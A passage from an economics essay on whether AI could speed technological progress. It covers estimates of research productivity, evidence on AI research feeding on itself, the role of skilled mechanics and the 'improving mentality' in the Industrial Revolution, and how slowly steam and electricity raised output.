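| Reinforcement learning (training AI by trial and error) | Authors | 1.6 (0.5 to 3.7) |
| Solvers for logic problems | Authors | 3.5 (1.3 to 6.9) |
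| Linear programming (a method of optimisation) | Authors | 1.1 (0.2 to 3.1) |

The brackets show 90% ranges, and three of the four include 1. With so little data, the results also depend heavily on what Erdil and colleagues assumed beforehand.

The differences between rows partly reflect what a doubling means in each case, so they do not show that chip designers are fifteen times better at research than other Americans. The chip industry routinely doubles chip density every two years, while national productivity takes about half a century to double. A value of r for one technology can therefore apply to another only if output and effort mean the same thing in both.

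A historical estimate of r can also mislead within a single field if it omits some of the inputs to research. Computer-vision researchers ran their experiments on increasingly powerful machines, but measuring research effort by counting authors attributes all the progress to the authors. If AI later multiplied the number of researchers while computing power stayed fixed, progress would be slower than the historical r suggests.

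### How growth models use these numbers

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) puts an idea production function inside a model of the whole economy. Spending on computing and better algorithms makes AI more capable, AI takes over more tasks, and the resulting output funds further investment and research. The model includes the extra cost of expanding quickly, which limits how fast firms can add computing power. Users can change the assumptions in an interactive version, which is sensible because nobody knows r well, but it makes the results useful mainly for comparing assumptions.

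Reinvestment greatly lowers the r that an economy needs. Suppose that output is A × K^α, where K is the stock of machines, including AI workers, and α sets how much extra output more machines bring. Erdil and colleagues show that if firms reinvest part of their output and research effort grows with K, growth accelerates when

r + α > 1

With r at 0.32, α must exceed 0.68, so doubling the machines must raise output by about 60%. The 60% in Erdil and Besiroglu's case for explosive growth comes from this calculation. If AI could do every job, α would be close to 1, and even a very low r would be enough for runaway acceleration. The American estimate of r is therefore evidence against such acceleration when the supply of machines is fixed, but not when the economy can keep building more of them.

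Technology can also grow very fast without any runaway, as long as research effort grows fast enough. With r at 0.32, research effort would have to multiply about 2.3-fold every year for productivity to grow 30% a year. Human research effort never grew nearly that fast, but *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that the world's AI computing capacity grows about 3.3-fold a year. Productivity could grow that fast only if AI did nearly all research, computing capacity kept multiplying, and slow experiments and other bottleneck tasks did not hold back the rest.

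In a 2025 report for Forethought, a research organisation, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson set reinvestment aside and asked whether better AI software alone could set off an acceleration. According to Cunningham and colleagues, Eth and Davidson's estimates, like those of Erdil and colleagues, imply that software progress would not accelerate if research effort stayed constant. Past progress needed growing numbers of researchers or computers, so any acceleration would have to come from AI adding to the research effort.

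### Is AI research already feeding on itself?

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure this loop with recent data in their paper on *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems help build better AI systems. They measure technology by algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when developers can train an equally capable system with half the computing power. They measure ability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a score that combines many tests of AI systems.

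By one estimate, efficiency has tripled each year while the number of researchers and the computing power for experiments have also roughly tripled. That makes r, the number of times efficiency eventually doubles when research effort doubles, about 1. Judging from past models, each doubling of efficiency adds about 4.5 points to the index. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points must double research effort again, so each point must increase effective research by roughly 15%.

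The estimated gain is below the threshold. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than its Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, when AI gave programmers little or no clear benefit. Anthropic's staff have since reported that a later model makes them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, but reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that feedback loops are "not currently strong enough" to sustain an acceleration, though they seem to be strengthening.

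The threshold depends on how fast algorithms have improved. The table repeats the calculation with other estimates of that rate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, keeping their assumption that research inputs triple each year.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | r | Extra research per point needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5-fold | 0.8 | 18% |
| 3-fold | 1.0 | 15% |
| 3.5-fold | 1.1 | 13% |
| 10-fold | 2.1 | 7% |

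The figure of 9% per point is probably far too high, though a gain that large would be enough if the tenfold estimate is right. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and a survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Researchers' time is also just one input to research. If salaries account for a third of the cost and computing for the rest, as in one estimate for training large models, making researchers four times as productive raises total research effort only about 1.6-fold (the cube root of four). That is about 3% per point, well below every threshold in the table.

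An average over 16 points could hide a recent change. If the whole fourfold gain had come during the last eight points, it would amount to 19% per point, or about 6% after the same allowance for computing costs. Two researchers at METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, helped write the paper. In a note on it (METR 2026), they call the calibration "very loose" and say they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration. The link they consider most uncertain is the effect of better models on the rate of algorithmic progress.

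Fixed computing power could weaken the loop in a way that past data would not reveal. Cunningham and colleagues point to evidence that algorithms have improved mainly for very large training runs. In the extreme case, a better algorithm would not help until developers had a bigger computer to run it on. AI might also quickly find the improvements that are easy to test and then run out of them. For instance, a program that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

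### Does more automation mean faster progress?

AI companies have plenty of evidence that AI does more of their work. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff went from writing code themselves to using chatbots for short pieces and then agents that write whole files. *RSI Is the New AGI*, an article about those findings, reports that Claude writes 80% of Anthropic's code, up from less than 5% before the company released its coding agent, and that code output per person has risen eightfold. Anthropic also compared its models with human researchers at choosing a project's next step. According to Cunningham and colleagues, the model it tested in April 2026 made the better choice 64% of the time, up from 50% for 2025 models.

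OpenAI's researchers have taken up AI coding just as quickly. Cunningham and colleagues cite the company's July 2026 statement that the share of its research computing used for AI coding had grown 100-fold in six months. Willison (2026), a software developer who writes about AI, describes a chart in which the median researcher's spending on coding agents rises from almost nothing in February to about $600 a day in late August. At that rate, spending over 250 working days would come to $150,000.

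These figures mostly measure research effort, not the progress it produces. Engineers can merge eight times as much code without finding eight times as many improvements, and the $600 a day that OpenAI is willing to pay for help doesn't measure what it discovers as a result.

The calculation by Cunningham and colleagues gives a rough idea of how much a feedback loop too weak to sustain itself can still amplify progress from other sources. With a gain of 9% per point, each improvement leads to a further 0.56 of an improvement, then 0.56 of that, and so on. The total is about 2.3 times the original improvement, so progress would eventually be 2.3 times as fast as people and computers could achieve without the feedback. With a gain of 3%, it would be only about 1.2 times as fast. The lower figure is more plausible because it counts computing power as well as researchers' time.

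The pace of progress alone does not show how strong the feedback loop is. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) compares the strength of feedback with the rising difficulty of research, using a number similar to the reproduction number of a disease. When the number passes 1, improvements begin to compound from one generation of AI to the next, but the acceleration may not be visible at first. A company that keeps buying more computers can make rapid progress even while the number is below 1.

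A more direct test, suggested by Cunningham and colleagues, would have AI companies give randomly chosen teams different amounts of labour and computing power and compare what they achieve. Because such experiments are expensive, the researchers also propose that companies ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the staff, twice the computing power, or both.

Even a self-sustaining loop in AI research might do little for other kinds of useful knowledge, because the loop requires only the abilities that improve algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues think a near-term acceleration in these narrow abilities, which would also help with mathematics and software, is more likely than a broad one.

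## Were skilled people and attitudes scarcer than knowledge?

An AI system can improve an algorithm or prove a theorem without handling any materials. But most new techniques also need people who can build them, and in the eighteenth century people who could do this well were often harder to find than good theory.

French authors wrote about machines at least as well as British ones did. *The Mechanics of the Industrial Revolution* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda, 2020) cites Gaspard de Prony's engineering textbook of 1790, whose chapter on steam engines was better than anything then available in English. But France had more trouble making things. Benjamin Huntsman, an English clockmaker, worked out in 1740 how to make high-quality steel in crucibles. His competitors in Sheffield soon copied him, while the French government paid for repeated attempts that failed. The work required an even, very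 high heat, and coal varied greatly from place to place. Furnace men knew how their local coal behaved but could not easily explain it to a visitor.

James Watt also depended on other people's skill. He built an experimental steam engine in Scotland in 1768, but its flimsy cylinder fitted badly. He made little progress until 1774, when he moved to Matthew Boulton's metal works in Birmingham and found an ironmaster, John Wilkinson, who could bore cylinders accurately. Watt once wrote that the main obstacle to building engines "is always smith-work".

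A furnace man's skill is also knowledge. The important difference is that it could spread only slowly, because he could train only a few people at a time, while a printer could make a thousand copies of de Prony's chapter.

### The mechanics behind the inventors

In *The Rate and Direction of Invention in the British Industrial Revolution*, Meisenzahl and Mokyr (2012) argue that Britain's advantage lay less in its famous inventors than in the people just below them. These were *tweakers*, who corrected and adapted other people's inventions, and *implementers*, who built, installed and repaired machines without necessarily inventing anything. Together they made up perhaps the most skilled 3 to 5% of the workforce, and most of them left no record.

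Meisenzahl and Mokyr used biographical dictionaries and industrial histories to compile a sample of 759 people born between 1660 and 1830 who had made some improvement but mainly put existing techniques into practice. Among those whose education they could establish, about two thirds had served an apprenticeship and about a quarter had attended a university. They found no record of training for 41% of the sample, so the overall share who had served an apprenticeship could be anywhere from 40% to 81%.

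The table, calculated from their counts, shows how many of these people never took out a patent and how many published or joined a scientific or technical society.

| Field | Never patented | Published or joined a society |
|---|---|---|
| Textiles | 19% | 9% |
| Iron and other metals | 29% | 43% |
| Instruments | 65% | 74% |
| Engineering other than transport | 39% | 75% |
| Whole sample | 40% | 52% |

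Outside textiles, many of these practical people took part in the Industrial Enlightenment. But publishing was one way to get into a biographical dictionary, so the figures probably overstate how much ordinary mechanics wrote or joined societies. The sample shows how British mechanics learned their trade, but it includes nobody from other countries, so it can't show that Britain had more of them than France.

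Migration is better evidence of a British lead. France recruited William Wilkinson, John's brother, to set up cannon foundries and blast furnaces, and paid him a very high salary of 60,000 livres a year. As late as 1840, a British official reported that the directors and foremen of cotton mills around Vienna were mostly English or Scottish.

Scholars disagree about how much special skill mattered. *Knowledge, Human Capital and Economic Development*, a study of Britain's great inventors between 1750 and 1930, finds few scientists, engineers or technicians among them until late in the nineteenth century. Most used commonplace skills to solve problems they saw in industry. That finding is a good reason to doubt that inventors needed expensive training, but it doesn't show whether the people who built their machines did.

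### Did industry grow where the mechanics were?

Kelly and colleagues tested the importance of skill by comparing England's 41 counties. They wanted to know why textile manufacturing grew in some and collapsed in others. They measured a county's success mainly by the share of its men who worked in textiles in 1831.

The study estimated the earlier supply of skill from the 1851 census, which gave workers' ages and occupations. Men in their sixties who worked as mechanics or toolmakers had mostly begun their apprenticeships in the 1790s, so the share of such men born in a county indicates how many it was training then. The estimates allow for wages, access to markets and several other differences between counties. A county with 10% more of these men had about a 21% higher share of its men working in textiles, for example 12.1% instead of 10%. Low wages also predicted textile growth, but literacy,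 banks, booksellers and distance from coal added little.

Gloucestershire, for example, dominated the English woollen industry in the mid-eighteenth century, but it had few mechanics and did not mechanize. By 1851 the industry had moved to the factories of West Yorkshire, where there were many mechanics.

Some spinning mills were already operating by the 1790s, so the mills might have attracted the mechanics rather than the reverse. To address this, Kelly and colleagues predicted each county's supply of mechanics from the fees watchmakers charged to take on an apprentice between 1750 and 1780, then used the prediction in place of the actual number. Fees should have been lower where many skilled metalworkers competed for apprentices. The estimated effect of 10% more mechanics rose from about 22% to 35%, but became much less certain, with a 95% range of roughly 9% to 68%. The method assumes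 that places with low fees had no other advantage for textiles, such as a more flexible labour market, which the data cannot fully establish.

As a check, the researchers looked at trades in which techniques had changed little, such as shoemaking and woodworking. The number of mechanics did not predict where these trades grew, which is what one would expect if mechanics mattered mainly for new machinery. But it did not predict where metalworking grew either. Kelly and colleagues explain that metalworking still relied on older skills in forging and smelting, which their measure did not capture. This explanation is plausible, but it means the statistical case depends on textiles. The later version, published in the *Journal of Political Economy* (Kelly, Mokyr and Ó Gráda 2023), keeps the main conclusion that industry grew where wages were low and mechanical skill was high.

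Skill can predict where industry grew even if a lack of it wasn't the main thing holding industry back. If mechanics had been scarce before the new machines appeared, the price of training should have risen. Meisenzahl and Mokyr cite Karine van der Beek's finding that between 1710 and 1772 England trained more apprentices for highly skilled trades, especially in the industrializing Midlands, yet their relative fees did not rise for long. A lack of skill could still hold up a demanding invention. Watt had trouble finding capable workmen in 1765, and poor workmanship helped delay his engine. But the wider shortage came late in the century, when demand for mechanics rose quickly. In 1791 the engineer John Rennie wrote that the cotton trade had taken many of London's best clock and instrument makers. This timing suggests the new machines caused much of the shortage.

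Employers then found ways to manage with less skill. Boulton and Watt, for instance, built engines in standard sizes so they could keep spare parts in stock and divide the work into simpler tasks. By the 1820s Manchester was the world centre for machine tools, which shaped iron parts that skilled workers previously had to make by hand.

Britain could respond this way because it already had many skilled workers. *The Wheels of Change* (2022) traces the training of British millwrights, who built and maintained water-powered machinery, back to the medieval economy. A country that started with few skilled people would have taken much longer to catch up. If each master trains one apprentice at a time for seven years, and every apprentice becomes a master, the number of masters can at most double every seven years. At that rate, 100 masters would need about 47 years to become 10,000, even if none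 died or retired.

If new techniques from AI require skills that people must learn by practice, growth will depend partly on how quickly people can learn those skills. AI might design a better battery in a week, but a factory would still need technicians who knew how to make it reliably.

### The improving mentality

The historian Anton Howes thinks an *improving mentality*, the habit of looking for things to improve, was scarcer than either knowledge or skill. In *Is innovation in human nature*, he argues that most people never innovate because it never occurs to them to try, and that people acquire the mentality from others who have it. Upcarta quotes a description of this mentality as a frame of mind, not a skill or a technique.

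Howes's favourite example is John Kay's flying shuttle of 1733. Weavers had always passed the shuttle, which carries the thread across a loom, from one hand to the other. Kay added a wooden box at each side to catch it and a string to jerk it across. The change made weavers far more productive, and it needed no new science, unusual materials or special skill. People had been weaving for thousands of years, so Howes concludes that earlier weavers had the means to improve the loom but lacked the idea of improving it.

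But an improvement can look easier in hindsight than it did at the time. Weavers may have tried similar devices that failed or that nobody recorded, and a faster loom was worth less where yarn was scarce or the market was small. We cannot tell from one invention how often people overlooked easy improvements.

Howes's broader evidence comes from more than 1,000 people who innovated in Britain between 1551 and 1851. He told the podcast Economics Detective (2017) that many of them knew one another and that a large fraction improved industries outside their own expertise. The second finding is harder to explain by skill alone, since training in one trade gave no obvious advantage in another. The personal links are weaker evidence, because successful people often meet after they succeed. To show that the mentality spread by contact, Howes would need to compare innovators with similar people who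 did not innovate and see which group had met more innovators beforehand.

If the improving mentality did spread this way, that could help explain why growth came so long after the new science. Suppose 20 people had it in 1551 and their number doubled every 30 years. There would be about 640 by 1701 and 20,000 by 1851, with nine tenths of the increase in the last century. The numbers are invented, but they show how a mentality can spread steadily and go almost unnoticed for generations. Such a spread would also give a reason for the large rise in inventive effort that Jones needed in his simulation of economic history.

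In *Capitalism's Cradle*, Howes says the mentality spread like a religion, which needs preachers as well as believers. Most British inventors, he says, improved things and encouraged others to do the same. He admits that he cannot explain why Britain was unique by studying Britain alone.

Improvement later became a paid job. The economist Hanlon uses patents and other quantitative evidence to argue that the rise of the engineering profession changed how people did innovation and design work. A manufacturer with no ideas of his own could hire an engineer to find improvements.

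The habit of improving things is probably much more common now. A comment on Howes's essay quotes a British survey in which 6% of people said they had modified or invented a product in the previous three years. If that share applied to all British adults, it would be about three million people. Many of them probably only adapted something for their own use, but the figure suggests that a shortage of would-be improvers limits growth less today than in 1750.

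### Can AI copy tacit skill?

A trained AI model can be copied to ten thousand computers and used immediately, far faster than someone who had learned a trade as an apprentice could teach it to that many people. If AI can learn tacit skill from experts, much of the historical delay in spreading such skill disappears.

The customer-support study behind Frey's figure of 14% suggests that AI can learn some of it. In *Generative AI at Work*, Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond (2023) followed 5,179 agents who answered technical questions from a software company's customers. The company introduced an AI assistant in stages, so the researchers could compare agents who had it with those still waiting for it. The assistant read each conversation and suggested replies. Its developers had trained it on earlier conversations and taught it to favour the kinds of reply the best agents gave.

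With the assistant, novices and less skilled agents resolved 34% more problems an hour, while the most experienced and skilled agents gained little. Agents with two months' experience who used the assistant did as well as agents with more than six months' experience who worked without it. The best agents had probably never written down all the habits that made them good, but the model could find many of those habits in the transcripts.

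Transcripts recorded almost everything the agents did. But puddlers, who stirred molten iron to refine it, learned "by doing, not by talking", according to a historian quoted by Meisenzahl and Mokyr. No text recorded how the iron felt through the rod. Cameras and sensors could record some skills of this kind, but only after someone had learned them, so AI may have no expert to imitate when a technique is new.

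*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a laboratory trial of whether AI advice could make up for a lack of practical experience. In the trial, 153 novices carried out a series of biology tasks by hand, some with access to AI models and the rest with only the internet. Leading models had already outscored experts on written tests of laboratory procedure and troubleshooting. If knowing what to do had been the main difficulty, the group with AI should have done much better.

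About four of the 77 participants with AI (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with about five of the 76 others (6.6%). One more success or failure would have changed the comparison noticeably. The result is consistent with AI having nearly doubled the true completion rate or having reduced it substantially.

The results for individual tasks are more informative because more people finished them. In cell culture (keeping living cells growing in a dish), 69% succeeded with AI and 55% without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The trial suggests that AI helped modestly with some steps but did not replace practice. But the trial used models from mid-2025, and later ones are much more capable. They might give better instructions or notice mistakes in a video, so the result is weak evidence about what AI can do in late 2026. It is also weak evidence about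 trained technicians, who already know how to handle the equipment and might gain more from good advice.

### Machines that do the work

Robots could remove the need to teach people. Once one robot had learned to fit a part, its software could run every similar robot. But factories would still have to build, install and maintain each robot. Early on, that work would need skilled people, much as the first machine tools did.

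Automated laboratories are a useful test because they combine AI with physical work. In 2023 Szymanski and colleagues described the A-Lab in California, where robots mixed and heated powders while software analysed the results and chose the next recipe. They reported 41 new compounds in 17 days. Leeman and colleagues checked the results the following year and concluded that the laboratory had discovered no new materials. The system made samples quickly but could not reliably identify them, largely because it automated the analysis of X-ray measurements, which take experience to interpret.

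In February 2026 OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported better results from a more recent project. GPT-5 designed experiments for Ginkgo's robots, which tested more than 36,000 mixtures for making a protein outside living cells. The best mixture reduced the cost of making the protein by 40%. This is a real gain from physical experiments, though the companies reported it themselves and people still handled the chemicals. The task also suited automation, because the robots repeated similar steps in standard plates and the system could measure how much protein each mixture produced.

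Few laboratories and factories are arranged this way. Boulton and Watt reduced their need for skilled labour partly by standardizing their engines, and firms today may also have to standardize their work before AI can do it. Tacit skill will probably remain a bottleneck for longer in work where the material or the site varies, such as repairing old buildings.

### Who would look for improvements?

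AI could supply the improving mentality more easily than manual skill. A company could tell thousands of copies of a model to examine every process in its factories and propose changes, and the copies would not need to meet an innovator first. If the economy has many overlooked improvements as simple as Kay's shuttle, finding them could raise output quickly without any new science.

Kay treated ordinary weaving as a problem to solve. Anthropic's test of how well its models choose a research project's next step measures a narrower ability, since someone had already decided each project's goal. A test of Kay's ability would have to give AI no problem, then check whether the improvements it found were worth having.

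Even an AI system that set its own research tasks would need equipment, data and money, so someone would have to want its results enough to provide them. It might take only a few such people. Kay's shuttle spread because his competitors copied it, even though angry weavers threatened him. If one firm used AI to cut its costs, competition could force its rivals to follow, as Mokyr thinks it did in the eighteenth century. Public hospitals and tax offices face less competitive pressure, so their managers would need their own reasons to want improvements.

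They would also have to decide what counts as an improvement. An AI system could find ways to shorten the average hospital visit, but some might leave patients less time with a doctor. The system could estimate both effects, but the hospital would still have to decide which matters more.

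## How long do new technologies take to raise output?

A new technology may take decades to affect national output, even if everyone wants it. The *diffusion lag* is the time between a technology's first working use and its widespread use. Economists have studied this lag most closely for *general-purpose technologies*, which have many uses, keep improving and lead to further inventions. Steam and electricity are the standard examples, and many economists expect AI to be another.

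### Steam before and after 1830

Thomas Newcomen built the first successful steam engine for pumping mines in 1712. Engines of his type burned about 30 pounds of coal per horsepower-hour (the work that one horsepower does in an hour), largely because the cylinder cooled and had to be reheated with every stroke. They were economical mainly at coal mines, where fuel was very cheap. James Watt's engine, with the separate condenser he patented in 1769, burned 12.5 pounds for the same work.

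Steam power still spread slowly. The table uses figures from Crafts (2004), *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*. The costs are not adjusted for inflation and are for a Lancashire textile mill, except the 1760 figure, which is for an engine at a mine.

| Year | Steam horsepower in Britain | Water horsepower in Britain | Yearly cost of one steam horsepower |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760 | 5,000 | 70,000 | £33.5 |
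| 1800 | 35,000 | 120,000 | £20.4 |
| 1830 | 165,000 | 165,000 | £20.4 |
| 1870 | 2,060,000 | 230,000 | £8.0 |
| 1907 | 9,659,000 | 178,000 | £4.0 (1910) |

Sixty years after Watt's patent, steam power had only caught up with water power. The cost of steam power to a mill had not fallen since 1800, and water remained competitive for many uses.

The largest savings came from using steam at high pressure. Cornish engineers tried this early in the nineteenth century because coal was very expensive there, and by the early 1830s their engines were saving £84,300 worth of coal a year. Lancashire's mills had cheap coal and needed steady power, so the Cornish design did not pay there. High pressure became worthwhile for mills only after a better boiler appeared in the early 1840s. Engineers put much more effort into it after 1850, when they learned from the theory of heat why it saved fuel. Coal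 use fell to about 5 lb per horsepower-hour in the middle of the century and 2 lb by the early twentieth century.

Ships depended even more on these savings, because an inefficient steamship had to fill much of its hold with coal. In 1870 steamships could profitably travel about 3,500 miles, and by the 1890s they could go from Britain to the Far East.

Much of steam's delay was therefore a delay in invention, and faster research could have shortened it. Crafts attributes the delay to the time people needed to understand steam's potential when science and technology were "relatively primitive", which fits Mokyr's account well. So a long diffusion lag is not always evidence that knowledge was plentiful and adoption slow.

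### Share times saving

Crafts measured steam's effect with *growth accounting*, a method that divides economic growth into contributions from different sources. For a technology that makes something cheaper, the method uses a simple rule:

gain in output ≈ share of total costs × proportional saving

Suppose power accounts for 2% of all costs in an economy and a better engine halves the cost of power. The economy can then produce about 1% more with the same resources. If the new engines take twenty years to spread, they add about 0.05% a year to growth. Even free power would raise output by only about 2% in total.

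Crafts uses the same method for 1870–1910. After inflation, the yearly cost of one steam horsepower fell from £7.9 to £4.0. Saving £3.9 on each of 9.659 million horsepower comes to £37.7 million, or 1.84% of national output. Spread over forty years, that is about 0.05% a year.

The rule shows why Watt's improvement had so little effect at first. Between 1760 and 1800, the productivity of steam power rose by 2.8% a year, compared with 1.7% a year between 1870 and 1910. But Britain had so few engines in the earlier period that the faster improvement added only 0.005% a year to national productivity, a tenth of what the slower improvement added later.

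Crafts then added the effect of giving each worker more steam-powered equipment, and included railways and steamships. The table shows steam's contribution to annual growth in output per worker, in percentage points.

| Period | Stationary engines | Railways | Steamships | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 0.01 | – | – | 0.01 |
| 1800–1830 | 0.02 | – | – | 0.02 |
| 1830–1850 | 0.04 | 0.16 | – | 0.20 |
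| 1850–1870 | 0.12 | 0.26 | 0.03 | 0.41 |
| 1870–1910 | 0.14 | 0.07 | 0.10 | 0.31 |

Steam had its largest effect on output about a century after Watt's invention and about 140 years after Newcomen's. Most of the early rise in that effect came from railways, which did not use Watt's engines.

The totals may exaggerate steam's importance, because investors who built railways would otherwise have put their money into something else. The economic historian Robert Fogel argued that only the gain in efficiency should count. Counting only that gain lowers the peak contribution from 0.41 to 0.21 points a year but does not change its timing. The figures also omit indirect benefits, such as the way better engines helped manufacturers concentrate production in large towns. Crafts expects that most of these benefits also came after 1850, which would strengthen his conclusion about timing. Growth accounting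 cannot test the separate argument that coal and steam released Britain from a shortage of land.

### Electricity and the factory floor

Thomas Edison began selling electric power in 1882, and a factory probably first used it to drive machinery the following year. *From Shafts to Wires* (Devine, 1983) describes how American manufacturers used electricity over the next half-century.

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long metal shafts hung from the ceiling, and belts carried the power down to the machines. The machines had to stand in rows parallel to the shafts. All the shafts turned all day, even when workers were using only a few machines, and a breakdown could stop the whole factory.

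At first, factory owners replaced the steam engine with an electric motor and kept the shafts and belts. In the 1890s some divided their machines into groups and gave each group a shorter shaft and its own motor. General Electric's works at Schenectady used 43 motors this way. Putting a separate motor on every machine, known as *unit drive*, became the usual method only in the late 1910s and the 1920s.

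| Year | Electric motors' share of power for driving factory machinery |
|---|---|
| 1899 | under 5% |
| 1909 | 25% |
| 1919 | 53% |
| 1929 | 78% |

Households were also slow to adopt electricity. The economic historian Paul David (1990) notes that only 3% of American homes had electric light in 1899. He used the history of electricity to explain why computers had not yet raised productivity much, though he had earlier warned that the comparison would have many limitations if readers took it very literally (David 1989).

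Power was such a small part of production costs that saving it could not have transformed manufacturing. Driving groups of machines with separate motors typically cut coal use by 20 to 25%, but fuel made up at most about 3% of a product's cost. The saving was therefore less than 1% of total costs. Even if driving machinery had cost nothing, total costs would have fallen by less than 10%, and probably by about 5%.

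Manufacturers often reported that electric drive gave them 20 or 30% more output from the same floor space, machines and workers. Without overhead shafts, they could arrange machines in the order of the work and use cranes to move heavy parts. Workers could control a machine's speed more precisely, and factories were brighter and cleaner. Owners could add new departments without rebuilding the power system.

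A forecaster in 1900 who applied the share-times-saving rule to power alone would have missed most of this benefit. The rule was correct, but the saving eventually applied to labour and buildings as well as fuel. Estimates of AI's effect can miss benefits in the same way if they count only the tasks that AI already makes cheaper. We should not rely on the figure of 20 to 30%, though, because it comes from reports summarised in 1901 by F. B. Crocker, an electrical engineering professor, and firms with disappointing results had less reason to publicise them.

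National figures are consistent with a late gain from electricity. The data in Devine's paper imply that output per hour in American manufacturing grew by 1.2% a year between 1899 and 1919 and by 5.6% a year in the 1920s. Assembly lines and other new methods were spreading at the same time, so electricity was not the only cause.

The long wait had several causes. *The Dynamo, the Computer, and ChatGPT* quotes David's explanation that manufacturers could not profitably replace old plants that still worked. Devine adds that toolmakers had designed their machines for belts. Even in 1904, several of the largest lathe makers had adapted only 30% of their products for individual motors. Many small firms also could not afford their own power station, so they had to wait for electricity companies to serve them.

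### Do newer technologies spread sooner?

Most countries waited longer for new technologies than Britain and the United States, which were technological leaders. In *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, Comin and Hobijn (2008) estimated the delay for 15 technologies in 166 countries. Records often do not show when a country first used a technology, so Comin and Hobijn inferred the date from how use of the technology grew afterward. Use tends to rise steeply at first and then more slowly, so a country where it is still rising steeply probably started later than one where it has begun to level off.

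For steam and motor merchant ships, this method gives starting dates of 1813 for the United States, 1868 for Argentina, 1901 for Japan and 1959 for Nigeria. Across all the technologies, the lag between invention and adoption averaged 47 years, with a median of 35. For every ten years later a technology was invented, the lag was 4.3 years shorter on average.

These dates are estimates, and some are poor. The two economists had enough data for 1,278 combinations of country and technology, but they discarded almost a third because in those cases the method implied that the country had adopted the technology more than ten years before it was invented.

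*How Do New Technologies Diffuse?*, a later study by Fink, Menéndez and Raffo of the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies and finds an average lag of 41 years. The table gives some of its results.

| Technology | Year of invention | Average lag (years) |
|---|---|---|
| Rail freight | 1825 | 75 |
| Electricity | 1882 | 49 |
| Cars | 1885 | 39 |
| Solar power | 1954 | 56 |
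| Personal computers | 1973 | 14 |
| Electric cars | 1973 | 37 |
| Wind power | 1978 | 23 |
| Internet | 1983 | 6 |
| 4G mobile networks | 2009 | 2 |

The study dates personal computers and electric cars to the same year, but electric cars took more than twice as long to spread. Most of the technologies with very short lags are digital. AI services used through a browser are likely to spread more like the internet, whereas robots and new kinds of power station may spread more like electric cars.

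The most recent lags also look shorter than they should. A technology from 2009 cannot yet have a measured lag of forty years, and one that is spreading very slowly may not have enough users to enter the data. But this does not explain the whole trend, because Comin and Hobijn found almost the same trend among technologies from before 1950, which had much more time to spread.

A short lag also does not mean that people use a technology heavily. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?* (Comin and Mestieri, 2014) found that over two centuries the lags of rich and poor countries became more similar, while the amounts they eventually used became less similar. Fink and colleagues estimate that developing economies use the average technology about 53% as intensively as advanced ones. For 4G, however, they measured how many people live within reach of a network, which is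 weak evidence of what those people do with it.

### Which delays could AI shorten?

The spread of steam power depended on better engines, which took time to develop, but improvements in AI reach users very quickly. A developer can replace the model on its own servers, and customers get the new version without buying anything. AI could also shorten similar delays for other technologies by helping researchers find improvements as important as the high-pressure boiler was to steam. Some users will still hold back if AI is unreliable. Lancashire's mill owners had good reason to reject an economical engine that ran unevenly, and a bank might similarly reject a model that was usually right but occasionally made an expensive mistake.

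Old equipment causes a longer delay, because an owner will keep an existing factory as long as running it costs less than building and running a new one. Suppose an old factory costs $80 per unit of output to run, while a new design would cost $60 to run plus $30 to repay the cost of building it. The new factory would cost $90 in total, so the owner keeps the old one. If AI improved the design until it cost only $40 to run, the total would fall to $70 and the owner should replace the old factory at once. Large improvements can therefore spread much sooner than small ones. Old equipment delays AI services less in offices, where workers already have computers, though AI suppliers must still build data centres and obtain electricity.

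Some technologies also take time to raise output because they need complements, the other things that make them useful. For electric motors, these included redesigned machine tools and a power supply. A firm using AI needs orderly records, software that an AI system can operate, and an agreement about who is responsible for the AI's mistakes. AI can write much of the connecting software and help sort the records, but it cannot settle legal responsibility, which requires an agreement between people or a court decision.

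Reorganisation brought the largest gains from electricity and will probably matter a lot for AI. In 1905 the Detroit Edison Company began lending motors to manufacturers and supplying engineers free of charge to install them properly. AI could provide a similar service by studying how a firm works, proposing a better way to organise it and training the staff. That would make expert advice much cheaper, but managers would still have to agree to changes that might eliminate their own jobs.

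The remaining delay comes from how statisticians measure output. In *The Productivity J-Curve* (2021), Erik Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson argue that firms adopting a general-purpose technology spend heavily on training, new procedures and other assets that national accounts mostly leave out. As a result, official figures understate productivity at first and overstate it later, a pattern they call the *productivity J-curve*.

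Suppose 100 workers produce $10 million of goods a year. The firm assigns ten of them to redesign its production for a year, so it produces only $9 million of goods and measured output per worker falls by 10%. If the redesign is worth $1 million, the firm's total production that year is still worth $10 million. When the ten return, output rises to $11.5 million. Measured output per worker rises by 28% in a year, though it is only 15% higher than before the redesign.

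The three economists estimated that American total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9% higher than official figures showed, once they counted hidden investment connected with computers and software. They inferred the size of this investment from firms' stock-market values, so the estimate will be too high if investors were too optimistic. The theory is also easy to misuse, because flat productivity could mean either that firms are building something valuable that isn't yet measured or that AI is not helping them. To tell these apart, we need evidence of what firms are changing. AI would shorten the dip in measured productivity if it could redesign firms' work itself, but faster research elsewhere would not.

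### Will AI spread at the pace of organisations?

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will transform the economy over decades. They distinguish between progress in AI methods, the development of useful products, and adoption. New methods can appear every few months, but people have to learn to use the products, firms have to change how they work, and governments may have to change laws. They think these changes limit the speed of adoption, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They cite a widely used hospital program for predicting sepsis (a life-threatening reaction to infection) that missed about two thirds of cases.

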